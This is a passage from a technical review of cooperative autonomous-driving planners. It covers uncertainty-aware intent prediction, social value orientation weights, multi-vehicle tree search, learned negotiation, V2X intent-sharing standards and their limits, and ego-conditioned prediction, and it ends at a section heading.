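iPLAN passes its estimates to the driving policy as if they were facts. More recent work also takes account of how uncertain they are. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, propose a system called UAMP that predicts which of five things each nearby driver will do next: keep their speed, accelerate, slow down, or change lanes to the left or right. In the terms used above, these are short manoeuvres. UAMP measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, which is 0 when one action is certain and about 1.6 when all five are equally likely.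 It then averages the entropies, giving more weight to closer cars, since an unpredictable driver 10 m away matters more than one 80 m away.

UAMP uses the average as a safety margin during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges a situation by its expected outcome under the predicted probabilities. UAMP considers every set of probabilities within the margin of the prediction and uses the one with the worst expected outcome. If the prediction gives a 10% chance that a neighbour will cut in, then with a margin of 0.3, UAMP trains as though the chance could be 40%. When every nearby driver is predictable, the margin shrinks towards zero and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

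The margin is crude because the distance between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 1, but a single nearby driver who is equally likely to do any of three things already has an entropy of 1.1. In that case, UAMP treats every outcome as possible, however unlikely the prediction, and trains for the worst one. It also multiplies the drivers' probabilities together as if they were independent, so before it applies the margin, it handles "who goes first" as poorly as any other method that considers drivers one at a time.

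Cheng and colleagues tested UAMP in the traffic simulator SUMO on roads with two, three and four lanes. It completed every run without a collision. Two learned planners that treated predicted intents as certain completed 91% to 100% of their runs, depending on the road. A rule-based car-following model also completed every run, so the collision figures alone do not show that inferring intent is necessary. UAMP did better than that model on comfort and speed. On the two-lane road, its cars took the same time to arrive, but their acceleration varied about a quarter as much. They arrived 9% sooner on the three-lane road and 16% sooner on the four-lane road.

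Tests that removed parts of the system give better evidence about the inference. Without intent prediction, the cars drove more slowly. With intent prediction but without the safety margin, they drove faster but crashed more often and gave a rougher ride. This fits the results from IGP2, where acting on the most likely goal saved time until a driver did something else.

The human drivers in these tests were simulated, and they differed only in how erratically they drove and how close they were willing to get, from 1.6 m for aggressive drivers to 2.6 m for cautious ones. Even within that narrow range, uncertainty slowed UAMP's cars. When most of the drivers were aggressive, the cars still had the smoothest ride but took 20.9 time steps to arrive, compared with 19.5 for the rule-based model and 18.2 for a learned planner that did not predict intent.

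## What makes a plan cooperative

A cooperative planner chooses the ego vehicle's motion by a joint objective, a score that counts the outcomes of several road users. Inferring what other drivers want is not enough, because a planner could use that knowledge purely to get ahead of them. Ulbrich, Grossjohann and colleagues (2015), in *Structuring Cooperative Behavior Planning Implementations for Automated Driving*, find the term hard to define and review several attempts. The most useful comes from Düring and Pascheka, who apply the word to behaviour rather than to drivers. They call a driver's behaviour cooperative if the driver knowingly and willingly raises the total utility of those involved, compared with some reference, and does more than the law or physics would force.

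### Cooperation, courtesy and self-interest

Suppose the ego vehicle is now in the line of traffic and another car wants to merge in front of it. Opening a gap delays the ego vehicle by 2 s and saves the merging car 6 s. Compared with keeping the gap closed, this reduces the total delay by 4 s, so a planner that minimizes the sum of both delays will open the gap.

A planner could also open the gap because of a fixed rule, such as always leaving 9 m beside an on-ramp. This is courteous, but the planner never compares the two delays, so it would give up 10 s even to save someone else 1 s. If the rule is a legal duty to give way, following it is not cooperation in Düring and Pascheka's sense. The law still leaves plenty of room for cooperation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* that traffic law forbids collisions during a lane change in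 congestion, but does not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to create the gap.

A planner that brakes only after a merging car has crossed the lane marking is reacting rather than cooperating. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Ulbrich and colleagues give the example of software that aborts a lane change when it detects a car in the next lane. This spares the other driver some stress, but any lane-change planner needs to do it.

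Selfish drivers can also coordinate. When two of them meet at a bottleneck, one may wait only to avoid a crash, without caring how long the other is delayed. An observer could easily mistake this for cooperation. The merging case distinguishes cooperation from selfish coordination, because a purely selfish planner would lose 2 s by opening the gap and gain nothing.

Researchers disagree about whether cooperation has to benefit everyone. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) calls an action cooperative if it improves the outcome for all agents, which would exclude opening a gap for another driver. *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kurzer, Engelhorn and Zöllner, 2018) requires only that the combined utility goes up. The broader definition is more useful for a planner because one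 driver usually has to give something up.

Cooperative actions are fairly rare. Naumann and Stiller (2017), in *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, cite a study of German traffic in which each road user acted cooperatively about once an hour on average. They conclude that it is reasonable to handle these situations with a separate method alongside the ordinary planner.

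### How much the other driver's time counts

The simplest joint objective adds a weighted sum of the other road users' rewards to the driver's own:

*R*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *λ* Σ *r*ⱼ

Here *r*ᵢ is the driver's own reward, the sum runs over everyone else, and *λ* is a cooperation factor between 0 (selfish) and 1 (everyone counts equally). In the merging case, opening the gap has a value of −2 + 6*λ*, so the driver opens it if *λ* is greater than 1/3.

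Social value orientation expresses the same trade-off as an angle *φ*. The concept comes from psychology, where it describes how people prefer to divide rewards between themselves and another person. For two drivers, the formula is:

*U* = cos(*φ*) × own reward + sin(*φ*) × other's reward

Dividing by cos(*φ*) shows that *λ* is equal to tan(*φ*), so a weight of 1/3 corresponds to about 18°. Schwarting and colleagues use four reference points on this scale, which give the following results for the gap:

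| Orientation | Angle | Score for opening the gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 6.0 | open |
| Prosocial | 45° | 2.8 | open |
| Individualistic | 0° | −2.0 | keep closed |
| Competitive | −45° | −5.7 | keep closed |

An altruistic driver ignores the 2 s and would open the gap no matter how much they lost by doing so. A competitive driver counts the other car's gain as a loss. The angle can represent both drivers, but a factor between 0 and 1 cannot. According to research cited by Schwarting and colleagues, about 50% of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic. A planner that assumes everyone is selfish will therefore often be wrong, although people may behave differently when they drive.

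The answer also depends on which road users the planner counts. If three cars follow closely behind the ego vehicle and each also loses 2 s, their combined loss cancels the merging car's gain, so opening the gap is not worthwhile for any value of *λ*.

Naumann and Stiller also account for right of way. They add up the costs of all road users, but count the discomfort of a car with priority an extra *u* times. If the ego vehicle has priority over the merging car, and delay is the only discomfort, opening the gap adds 2(1 + *u*) to the total cost and removes 6, so the planner opens it only when *u* is below 2. In their simulation of a narrow stretch of road, the closer car went first when there were no signs, but a priority sign could reverse the order. Because priority changes the costs but doesn't rule out any maneuver, the planner can still violate right of way when it has no feasible alternative.

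Safety is harder to fit into a weighted sum. In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) trained simulated cars to drive past a pedestrian who may want to cross. The car's own reward included −100 for a collision and +40 for reaching its goal. The pedestrian's reward depended on how fast they crossed in front of the car. The formula multiplied the car's own reward by cos(*φ*), so a more altruistic car had a smaller penalty for hitting someone, about −17 at 80°. The pedestrian's reward fell towards zero at close range, so the car gained nothing by stopping right beside them, but keeping collisions out of the trade-off would be safer. Schwarting and colleagues do this by treating safety as a constraint that every plan must meet.

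Choosing a high weight does not guarantee cooperative driving either. Crosato's team at first got aggressive cars even at angles close to 90°, because the simulated pedestrian was so cautious that the cars never learned that braking was beneficial. The team solved this by first training the cars with a reckless pedestrian who always crossed. In the sample runs they show, cars trained at 40° and 80° then gave way, while cars trained at 0° drove past first.

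### Searching every car's actions together

A joint objective can score a plan for several cars, but the planner still has to find a good one. A research group in Karlsruhe, Germany, developed a series of planners for this between 2018 and 2020, all based on Monte Carlo tree search. Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner (2018), in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe the basic method, which repeats the first five of these steps many times:

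1. For every car, including the ego vehicle, the search picks an action, guided by that car's own average scores so far.
2. It applies all of these actions at once and computes where the cars end up.
3. On reaching a situation it has not explored, it continues with random actions until the end of the planning period.
4. It gives each car its own reward plus *λ* times the rewards of the others.
5. It updates each car's average score for the action it took.
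6. When the computing time runs out, the ego vehicle carries out only its own best first action.

The method is decentralised because the cars do not communicate and the ego vehicle controls only itself. It uses the actions that the search finds for the other cars as a forecast of what they will do. Keeping separate averages for each car saves a lot of memory. With five basic actions per car, eight cars have 390,625 possible combinations at each step, but only 40 individual actions.

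The drawback is that an action's average score depends on what the other cars did in the simulations, so the forecast of another driver can change during the search without any new evidence about that driver. Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car approach a bottleneck. For the ego vehicle, going first scores 10 if the other car waits and −100 if it doesn't, while waiting always scores 6. In the first 50 simulations of going first, the other car waits 45 times, so the average is −1 and waiting looks better. As the search continues, the other car's own averages make it avoid collisions more often. After 1,000 such simulations, it has waited 980 times, the average for going first is 7.8, and the ego vehicle goes first.

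The first planner groups basic actions into four macro-actions: overtake, merge in, make room and reach the desired speed. An engineer specifies only the start and end conditions for each. For example, overtaking can start when the car is behind a slower vehicle and there is a lane to the left, and it ends when the car is in front of that vehicle. The search chooses both the macro-action and the basic actions within it. The grouping lets the search look further ahead with fewer simulations.

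Kurzer and colleagues tested this on three cars driving in one lane at 15 m/s, 20 m apart. The desired speed was 25 m/s for the rear car, 20 m/s for the middle car, and 15 m/s for the front car. Each car ran its own copy of the planner with *λ* = 1. The rear car moved two lanes to the left, the middle car moved one, and both passed the front car, which made room for them.

In a second scenario, two cars travelled at 25 m/s on a three-lane road where parked vehicles blocked the outer lanes. Searching with macro-actions produced better plans than an ordinary search once the planner ran more than about 100 simulations. Letting the ordinary search look further ahead made its plans worse. Long sequences of random actions usually ended in a collision, so almost every action looked dangerous and the car slowed to a halt. This version of the frozen robot problem comes from how the planner searches,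 and it occurs even though the planner assumes that everyone cooperates.

Five basic actions are too coarse for squeezing past another car on a narrow road, so in their work on continuous actions, Kurzer and colleagues let each car combine any change in speed with any sideways shift. The search starts with a few combinations and adds more as it revisits a situation. It also sorts them into nine groups, such as "accelerate" or "change left while braking", so that it can find a promising group before refining the exact movement. After each simulation, it applies part of the result to similar actions, which means it gains more information from each run.

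Planning with and without cooperation was compared in two scenarios. In the first, parked cars narrowed the road so that the ego vehicle and an oncoming car could pass each other only if one of them moved over. When the planner assumed that the other car would keep its speed, the ego vehicle had to brake hard. When it assumed cooperation, both cars slowed only slightly. In the second scenario, the ego vehicle had to merge between two moving cars. It almost stopped when the planner assumed that they would keep their speed. When the planner assumed cooperation, one car sped up a little, the other slowed a little, and the ego vehicle merged between them.

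These results show that cooperation can produce plans that a predict-then-plan system would miss. In both cases, though, the other cars behaved as the planner assumed, so the results don't establish that assuming cooperation is wise. The comparison was also qualitative, based on graphs of the cars' speeds and positions.

The third planner uses a neural network to guide its search. Kurzer, Fechner and Zöllner (2020), in *Accelerating Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Learned Heuristics*, trained the network on about 1.3 million actions that the continuous planner had chosen in 15 simulated scenarios. For each car, the network takes less than 5 ms to predict which regions of the action space are promising. At 100 simulations per decision, adding the network raised the average share of runs without a collision from about 50% to 67%. At 8,000 simulations, it raised the share only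 from 78% to 79%. With or without the network, the planner could not reliably solve three of the scenarios, two of which combined awkward obstacles with four and eight vehicles.

The network sometimes led to more collisions. In a scenario where a car could merge ahead of two others, between them or behind them, the ordinary search avoided a collision in 97% of runs at 8,000 simulations, compared with only 38% when it used the network. This version of the network described the promising actions as two clusters, although there were three ways to merge. A version with three clusters avoided a collision in 84% of runs at 1,000 simulations but only 42% at 8,000. The researchers had no real dataset of cooperative city driving to train on, so the network learned only how their own planner cooperates.

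### A street with room for one car

Tree search must compute a new plan every time. Training a neural network with other cars in simulation can do most of this computation in advance. *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (Killing, Villaflor and Dolan, 2021) applies this approach to a residential street with parked cars on both sides. Two cars that cannot send each other messages meet head-on, neither has priority, and one must pull into a gap between the parked cars.

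When the cars are less than 80 m apart, each one gets a reward proportional to

(1 − *c*) × own speed + *c* × other car's speed

where *c* ranges from 0 for a selfish car to 0.5 for one that doesn't mind who makes progress first. This is the same trade-off again, with *λ* equal to *c*/(1 − *c*). Each car knows its own *c* but not the other's. There are also rewards for getting through and penalties for colliding or running out of time.

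Each car chooses whether to follow the shared lane, pull over or stop where it is. It chooses again after a randomly varying interval of 0.2–0.3 s, because real drivers do not take turns to decide. During training, a second network that scores the actions receives the other car's *c*, steering and acceleration. The network that drives the car never receives these, so it has to learn behaviour that works whether the other car is selfish or cooperative.

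The trained cars got through in 99.09% of runs when they met copies of themselves, compared with 89.10% and 96.40% for two rule-based planners. The simpler planner pulled into the next gap once the oncoming car was closer than 90 m. The other calculated which gap each car could reach in time. Both failed mainly when the two cars were in mirror-image positions with the same options, because the same rule then made both cars do the same thing. The trained cars could usually break the tie. Killing and colleagues attribute this to the cars picking up on small details of each other's movement.

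The success rate was almost the same, at 99.05%, when the cars met partners from separate training runs. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about how the cars would do with people, because those partners had learned with the same algorithm and the same kind of reward as the cars. A failure rate of about one in a hundred would also be far too high for a situation that the researchers describe as everyday.

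The best-performing network succeeded in 99.5% of runs with *c* = 0.3 (*λ* ≈ 0.43, or an angle of about 23°). More cooperation than this made journeys slower. On their project page, Killing and colleagues describe how two highly cooperative cars become indecisive because neither has a preference about who goes first. An equal weighting gives the same total score whichever car goes first, so something else has to break the tie.

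*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about groups of automated vehicles on a highway. The researchers trained the vehicles with a reward based on social value orientation and found that traffic flowed best and most safely when the orientation was between selfish and selfless. The vehicles can also help one human driver at another's expense. In one illustration, two automated vehicles slow down a human-driven car so that another human driver can reach an exit. This may raise the total reward, but the first driver has not agreed to slow down.

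*Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a related planner that adapts how far ahead it predicts while it negotiates a narrow lane. It finished faster than a planner with a fixed prediction period, partly because it hesitated less. Its developers then tried it in a real car on a narrow road.

More recent systems use language models to negotiate. In *CoLMDriver* (2025), each car's model receives an instruction to reach a consensus that is safe and efficient for all the vehicles in the conflict, so the joint objective is expressed in words instead of as a number. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents for automated and human-driven vehicles bargain over shares of the road. In one example, the agent for the automated vehicles starts by publicly claiming 70% while privately aiming for 65%. The two agents' public claims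 add up to 110% at first, then 105%, and finally 100%, which both can accept. Both systems need a way to exchange messages, which the cars on the narrow street do not have.

### When other drivers do not share the objective

The main objection to cooperative planning is that other drivers may not share the objective the planner assigns them. The Karlsruhe planners give every car the same reward function. With *λ* = 1, the search predicts that a driver will give up 2 s to open a gap that saves another vehicle 6 s, because the total improves by 4 s. A real driver with a social value orientation of 10° would keep the gap closed. If the ego vehicle is already moving over, it is heading for a gap that will not open. Overestimating cooperation in this way also led to collisions in the on-ramp tests by Mustafa's team.

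A planner that wrongly expects another driver to cooperate may be able to correct its plan as it goes. Kurzer and colleagues tested this with an oncoming car that held a constant speed and never reacted to the ego vehicle. When the oncoming car was slow, the ego vehicle went through the bottleneck first, and when it was fast, the ego vehicle changed its plan and waited. But both cars began about 95 m from the obstruction, which left plenty of time to replan. A car already halfway into a 6 m gap has much less time. Naumann and Stiller guard against this by using a cooperative plan only if a safe "plan B" remains available.

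A better reply is to estimate each driver's weight instead of assuming it. Schwarting and colleagues do this while the car is driving:

1. They learn from recorded traffic how much drivers care about things like progress, comfort and distance from other cars.
2. For each of several possible angles, they calculate how a driver with that orientation would move, given that the other drivers are also pursuing their own objectives. (This is a game, and they solve it for a Nash equilibrium.)
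3. They compare the calculated paths with the driver's actual path. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
4. They use the estimated angle to predict what the driver will do next and to plan the ego vehicle's response.

The predictions were tested on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline model treated other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes. With the baseline's squared position error set to 1.0, a model of merging as a game between purely selfish drivers had an error of 0.947. Using the best fixed social value orientation for each merge reduced the error to 0.821, and updating the estimate during the merge reduced it to 0.753. Social value orientation therefore accounted for most of the 25% improvement, while modelling the interaction as a game between selfish drivers accounted for about 5 points.

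This is good evidence that other drivers' weights matter and that a planner can partly infer them. It is weaker evidence that the weight is a lasting driver trait, since an estimate that changed during the merge did better than the best constant one. In one recorded merge, the driver behind the gap looked selfish after 2 s, more prosocial after 5 s while dropping back to make room, and selfish again once the other car had merged. Merging drivers also looked more competitive than those who were not merging. The estimated angle depends partly on the situation, so a planner cannot safely estimate it on an open road and apply it at the next on-ramp.

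As with any conditional intent, the planner also has to decide whether to start merging before it has a reliable estimate of the other driver's angle. Schwarting and colleagues simulated a merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°. The estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain before the cars began to interact, converged quickly during the merge, and drifted away again afterwards.

Even clear behaviour can have more than one explanation. The planner observes only whether the driver opens the gap, which depends on both the weight and how much the driver minds the delay. A driver in a hurry might count each lost second double, so the 2 s delay feels like 4 s and the threshold rises from 18° to about 34°. If this driver has an angle of 25° and keeps the gap closed, a planner that counts the delay as 2 s will infer an angle below 18°. It will then underestimate how willing the driver is to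 help when helping takes no time.

Inattention is more dangerous than selfishness. Even a completely selfish driver brakes to avoid a crash, because it would harm that driver too, but a driver looking at a phone does not. Both may hold the same speed as the ego vehicle approaches, so the planner could label the distracted driver as selfish and wrongly rely on last-second braking. No angle describes a driver who is unaware of the ego vehicle, because the formula applies only to drivers who are weighing both outcomes.

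Finally, people may treat automated vehicles differently from human drivers. A planner with an angle of 45° gives way whenever the other driver gains more than the automated vehicle loses, and a selfish driver who notices this can push in every time. Kurzer and colleagues mention earlier cooperative planners with added fairness rules to stop cooperation from becoming one-sided. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* reports a driving-simulator experiment in which people believed that the automated vehicles drove defensively. Their brain activity, and to some extent their decisions, suggested that they valued the same actions differently with an automated vehicle than with a human driver. Weights estimated from traffic between people, such as the merges on Highway 101, may therefore overestimate how generously drivers will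 treat a cautious automated vehicle.

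## Sending intent by message instead of inferring it

After the collision between Talos and Skynet, both teams hoped vehicles might one day exchange messages about their intent. An automated vehicle already has a plan, so it could transmit that plan by radio instead of leaving others to infer it from its movements.

### Four classes of message

The engineering society SAE International divides such communication into four classes in its standard J3216, first issued in 2020. The current version is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). Suppose that the vehicle behind the gap in the merging example is also automated and has a radio. The classes would then look like this:

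| Class | What the message contains | In the merging example |
|---|---|---|
| A: status-sharing | the sender's position and speed, and what it perceives | "I am here, moving at 4 m/s" |
| B: intent-sharing | what the sender plans to do | "I will hold 4 m/s for the next 5 s" |
| C: agreement-seeking | proposals, acceptances and refusals | "Will you slow by 1 m/s?" "Yes" |
| D: prescriptive | an instruction that the receiver has agreed in advance to obey | "Slow by 1 m/s" |

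A vehicle that receives a Class A or B message can ignore it. Class D does not depend on willingness, according to *Prescriptive cooperation*, an entry in the EU-funded CCAM Taxonomy glossary. The entry gives the example of a fleet operator commanding its own vehicles. Roadside equipment can also give the instructions, as in the merge that SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes.

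The simplest intent message is a turn signal. A radio message can hold a whole trajectory, which is a path with times, speeds and headings along it. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), from the European standards body ETSI, distinguishes several kinds of trajectory. The reference trajectory is the one a vehicle is currently driving, a requested trajectory is one it asks a partner to drive, and an alternative trajectory is a partner's counterproposal.

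The difference between Classes B and C matters in the merging example. If the vehicle behind the gap accurately transmits its plan to keep 6 m from the car ahead, the ego vehicle still waits, because that plan, like the perfect forecast in section 1, assumes the ego vehicle stays in its lane. A single planned trajectory does not express a conditional intent, such as a readiness to slow down if another vehicle merges, so the ego vehicle has to ask.

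### What watching cannot reveal

The main argument for messages is that a road user's past motion does not always reveal what they will choose to do next. ETSI points out that a road user's manoeuvre depends on things no sensor can observe, such as the chosen route and preferences about comfort. Other road users allow for this uncertainty by driving more slowly and waiting for larger gaps.

*Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) simulates a highway merge in which one automated car cannot at first infer another's intent by watching it. One car enters from a ramp at 20 m/s while the other approaches in the nearest highway lane at 30 m/s, among four simulated human drivers. The highway car gets one of four intents at random: hold its speed, move left, speed up or slow down. It holds its speed until it reaches a randomly chosen point, then acts on its intent. Until it nears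 the first point that could be chosen, even an ideal observer could give each intent a probability of no more than 25%.

The ramp car learned to merge by reinforcement learning, either with the other car's intent as an input or with zeros in its place. Mahajan and Zhang trained it five times each way. With the intent, all five training runs produced a crash-free policy. Without it, one run in five failed to produce one when the highway car held its speed, and one or two in five failed when the highway car slowed down. The paper's "crash rates" of 20% and 40% are these shares of training runs, not shares of merges that ended in a crash.

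Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the sample merges show how the information helped. When the highway car was going to slow down, the informed ramp car merged in front of it at full speed, while the uninformed one braked and merged behind it when it was already slow. However, the highway car's choice mattered about as much as knowing it. The uninformed ramp car scored 2.7 to 3.1 when the highway car moved left, while the informed one scored 2.7 when the highway car held its speed. The highway car chose its intent without regard to the ramp car, and Mahajan and Zhang left choosing a helpful intent to later work.

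Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MAPPO-PIS*, go further and write that previous actions do not reveal intents. This is too strong, since cars often slow down well before a turn, and IGP2 used such evidence successfully. Their system is a more ambitious test of messages, with several automated vehicles merging among simulated human drivers. At each step:

1. Each automated vehicle chooses an action and sends the others the positions, speeds and headings it expects over the next eight steps.
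2. The software ranks the automated vehicles by urgency. A vehicle on the ramp ranks higher, especially near the end of the ramp, and so does one close behind another car.
3. In that order, it checks each vehicle's trajectory against the transmitted ones and against forecasts for the human drivers, who send nothing.
4. If two trajectories conflict, it replaces the vehicle's action with the one that keeps the largest safety margin.

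In the denser traffic, with three to six automated vehicles and as many human drivers, collisions took up 1% of time steps, compared with 3% for the same learning method without these additions. (The paper's text gives 2% in one place.) With a mixture of timid, normal and aggressive human drivers, the figures were 4% and 9%. These figures are worse than they look because they are shares of time steps, and one collision step in a run of 100 steps gives 1%. The vehicles also drove more slowly, at 21.6 m/s instead of 23.6 m/s. Guo and colleagues added the messages and the safety correction together, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from sharing intent.

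### Asking for a gap

Later work has concentrated on agreements between vehicles. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) simulates lane changes on a highway with three lanes in each direction. When a car in the next lane is in the way, the ego vehicle checks whether it could change lanes if that car braked at 2 m/s² for one second. If so, it sends a request every 100 ms and gives up if it gets no reply within a second. Once the other car accepts, the ego vehicle changes lanes while sending confirmations, and abandons the attempt if it takes over 3 s longer than estimated.

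The researchers compared two ways of deciding when to send a request, one that assumed nearby vehicles would keep their speed and one that used the plans those vehicles shared. Sharing plans raised the proportion of completed lane changes from 57% to 85% in lighter traffic and from 41% to 79% in heavier traffic. Much of the improvement came from avoiding requests that had no chance of success. In heavier traffic, failed attempts fell from 5.2 to 1.6 per vehicle per hour, while successful ones rose only from 5.1 to 6.2. An attempt counted as failed if the lane change was too late or the ego vehicle changed its plan, so these figures do not measure crashes.

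The comparison favours messages because the simulation calculated shared plans using the same rules that moved the vehicles, for all vehicles up to 500 m ahead, while the alternative was a constant-speed forecast. A constant-acceleration forecast did about as well as the constant-speed one. A planner that inferred intent would probably perform somewhere between these forecasts and the shared plans, but the study did not include one.

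Engineers have also shown that the messages work between real vehicles. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, sent intent messages with commercially available radios. Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026), in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, tested a negotiated merge on a proving ground. A prototype under automated highway control received another vehicle's request to cut in, slowed to open a gap and let it in. The test is good evidence that such a negotiation can run in real time, but it involved only two cooperative vehicles on a test track, so we can infer little from it about how often the negotiation would succeed in traffic. *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) describes a physical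 implementation whose messages also include the trajectories of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

Vehicles could also negotiate in ordinary language, as in CoLMDriver and *Sharing the Road*, but the case for this over structured messages is still weak. A sentence can give a reason or a condition, such as needing an exit in 300 m, that a list of positions leaves out. But a planner cannot check "after you" for collisions until something converts it into positions and times. Negotiation can also take too long. The bargaining example in *Sharing the Road* took three rounds of offers. If each round took a second, a car at 25 m/s would travel 75 m before reaching an agreement, and Molina-Masegosa's lane-change protocol would already have timed out.

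### European standards are unfinished

Europe has no finished standard for these negotiations. ETSI's specification for manoeuvre coordination messages, TS 103 561, was at draft 0.0.9 in January 2025, and Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu still called it ongoing a year later. The newer version of ETSI's routine status message can also include a planned trajectory, about once a second, but this is optional. The US counterpart is further along. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) defines both the messages and the rules for exchanging them, although sharing intent is optional there too.

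EU law does not settle the matter either. The European Commission adopted a regulation on cooperative vehicle systems in 2019, but it never entered into force, according to the Commission's *Report on the implementation of Directive 2010/40/EU* (2026). The Commission held a workshop on new specifications in June 2025 and planned a supporting study for 2026. In September 2025, road authorities and carmakers published the first release of a common communication profile for existing services.

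### How often two equipped vehicles meet

Suppose a share *q* of vehicles, spread at random through traffic, can exchange intent messages. The chance that both vehicles in a pair are equipped is *q*². A merge may involve three vehicles, the ego vehicle and those on either side of the gap, and the chance that all three are equipped is *q*³.

| Share equipped | Both vehicles in a pair | All three in a merge |
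|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% |

Messages can settle an encounter only if both vehicles have radios, so at 20% adoption they can settle one encounter in 25. For someone who buys an equipped car, the figure is one in five, because only the other vehicle might lack a radio.

Simulations that assume universal adoption differ greatly from these conditions. In the heavier traffic of Molina-Masegosa's study, about 38 vehicles occupy the 500 m of road ahead. Even at 90% adoption, the chance that all of them transmit is about 2%. A partial set of plans would still help, but the study does not show how much.

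Even in Europe, one of the leading regions, only about 1% of cars have cooperative communication. A Toyota engineer quoted by Traffic Technology Today counted 2.5 million such vehicles on European roads, and the EU alone has roughly 250 million cars. Most of these vehicles are probably Volkswagens, since *It starts with a signal*, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, reports that Volkswagen has built 2.3 million with such radios. They mainly share their status, through warnings and position data, so even fewer can negotiate a merge.

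Assuming that vehicles mix randomly is pessimistic for fleets that work in one place. Suppose that a quarter of a city's traffic is in a district where 80% of vehicles are equipped, and no vehicles elsewhere are. Overall adoption is still 20%, but both vehicles are equipped in 16% of encounters, compared with 4% under random mixing. Including encounters with pedestrians and cyclists lowers these percentages unless they carry a compatible device.

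### Late, lost and false messages

Even an equipped vehicle can mislead others if it changes its plan and the update arrives late or not at all. If a vehicle starts braking at 3 m/s² and the ego vehicle misses the update, the braking vehicle is 1.5 m behind its old planned position after one second and 6 m behind after two, which is the whole gap in the merging example. Message loss was negligible in Molina-Masegosa's simulations, but these kept negotiations at least 500 m apart. A truck, a building or deliberate jamming could also block the signal, so the ego vehicle must never treat a lack of messages as proof that the road is empty.

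ETSI identifies position error as a critical limitation. A vehicle with an inaccurate estimate of its own position may unintentionally transmit a trajectory in the wrong lane. A digital signature would not catch this error, because it can show who sent a message but not whether the contents are true. Deliberately false messages need a further defence, and in *Intelligent Transport Systems* (2023) the European Commission asks standards bodies for ways to detect misbehaving senders and withdraw trust from them.

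Honest senders can also depart from their plans. ETSI expects automated vehicles to follow theirs unless something unexpected happens, but human drivers may ignore the route their navigation system has transmitted. CCAM Taxonomy's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* notes that even after an agreement, participants may not carry out a planned action, and that everyone must drive competently whatever the others do.

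A planner can allow for all of this by treating a message as evidence and updating its belief as usual. Suppose the ego vehicle gives a 50% chance that the vehicle behind the gap will make room, and then receives a message promising that it will. If 95% of vehicles that will make room send this message, and 5% of those that won't also send it, the belief rises to 95%. As in section 1, 80% of yielding vehicles slow down at this point, compared with 20% of others. If the vehicle behind the gap does not slow, the belief drops to 83%, and if a second, independent check gives the same result, it drops to 54%. A planner that took the promise as certain would stay at 100% and keep moving over.

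### When a message can replace inference

Messages can replace inference where every vehicle that matters can transmit, has committed to its plan and will stop safely if the radio fails. A freight yard closed to pedestrians, where one operator controls all the vehicles, could meet these conditions. Public roads will not meet them as long as people walk, cycle and drive older cars there.

On public roads, messages are most useful when a car's motion reveals least about its intent, such as when it is waiting at a junction or has not yet begun to open a gap. They add little once a car is visibly braking for a turn. J3216 states that it does not imply that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. An accepted request can let the ego vehicle begin a merge sooner, but it should still watch whether the gap opens and keep enough room to pull back if it doesn't.

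## Anticipating how others will respond to the car's own move

Most drivers on public roads cannot receive a request for a gap, so the planner has to predict how they would respond if the ego vehicle moved over. This requires ego-conditioned prediction, a forecast of what others will do if the ego vehicle follows a given plan. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) contrasts this with ordinary, "passive" prediction.

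### Two forecasts of one merge

In the merging example, suppose that one in ten cars passing the gap edges towards it. The driver behind opens the gap for 70% of those cars and for none of the others. An ordinary forecast averages over all the passing cars and gives a 7% chance that the gap will open, whatever the ego vehicle does next. An ego-conditioned prediction gives 70% if the ego vehicle edges over and 0% if it stays in its lane. Both forecasts match the recorded traffic, but only the ego-conditioned one gives the planner a reason to try the merge.

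A neural network can learn such forecasts from ordinary recordings. During training, the 2021 model sometimes receives one vehicle's recorded future path as an extra input and predicts the paths of the others. On the road, the planner can use each plan it is considering as that input.

A planner can also measure its influence by comparing forecasts made with and without the ego vehicle. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) did this with hand-written rules and attributed the whole difference to the ego vehicle, although a real driver may be braking for a car farther ahead. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) used the difference to score each nearby vehicle and trained its predictor to be most accurate for those with high scores. The ego vehicle was present in every training run, so the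 forecast without it could not be compared with any recording.

### Observing a merge and choosing one

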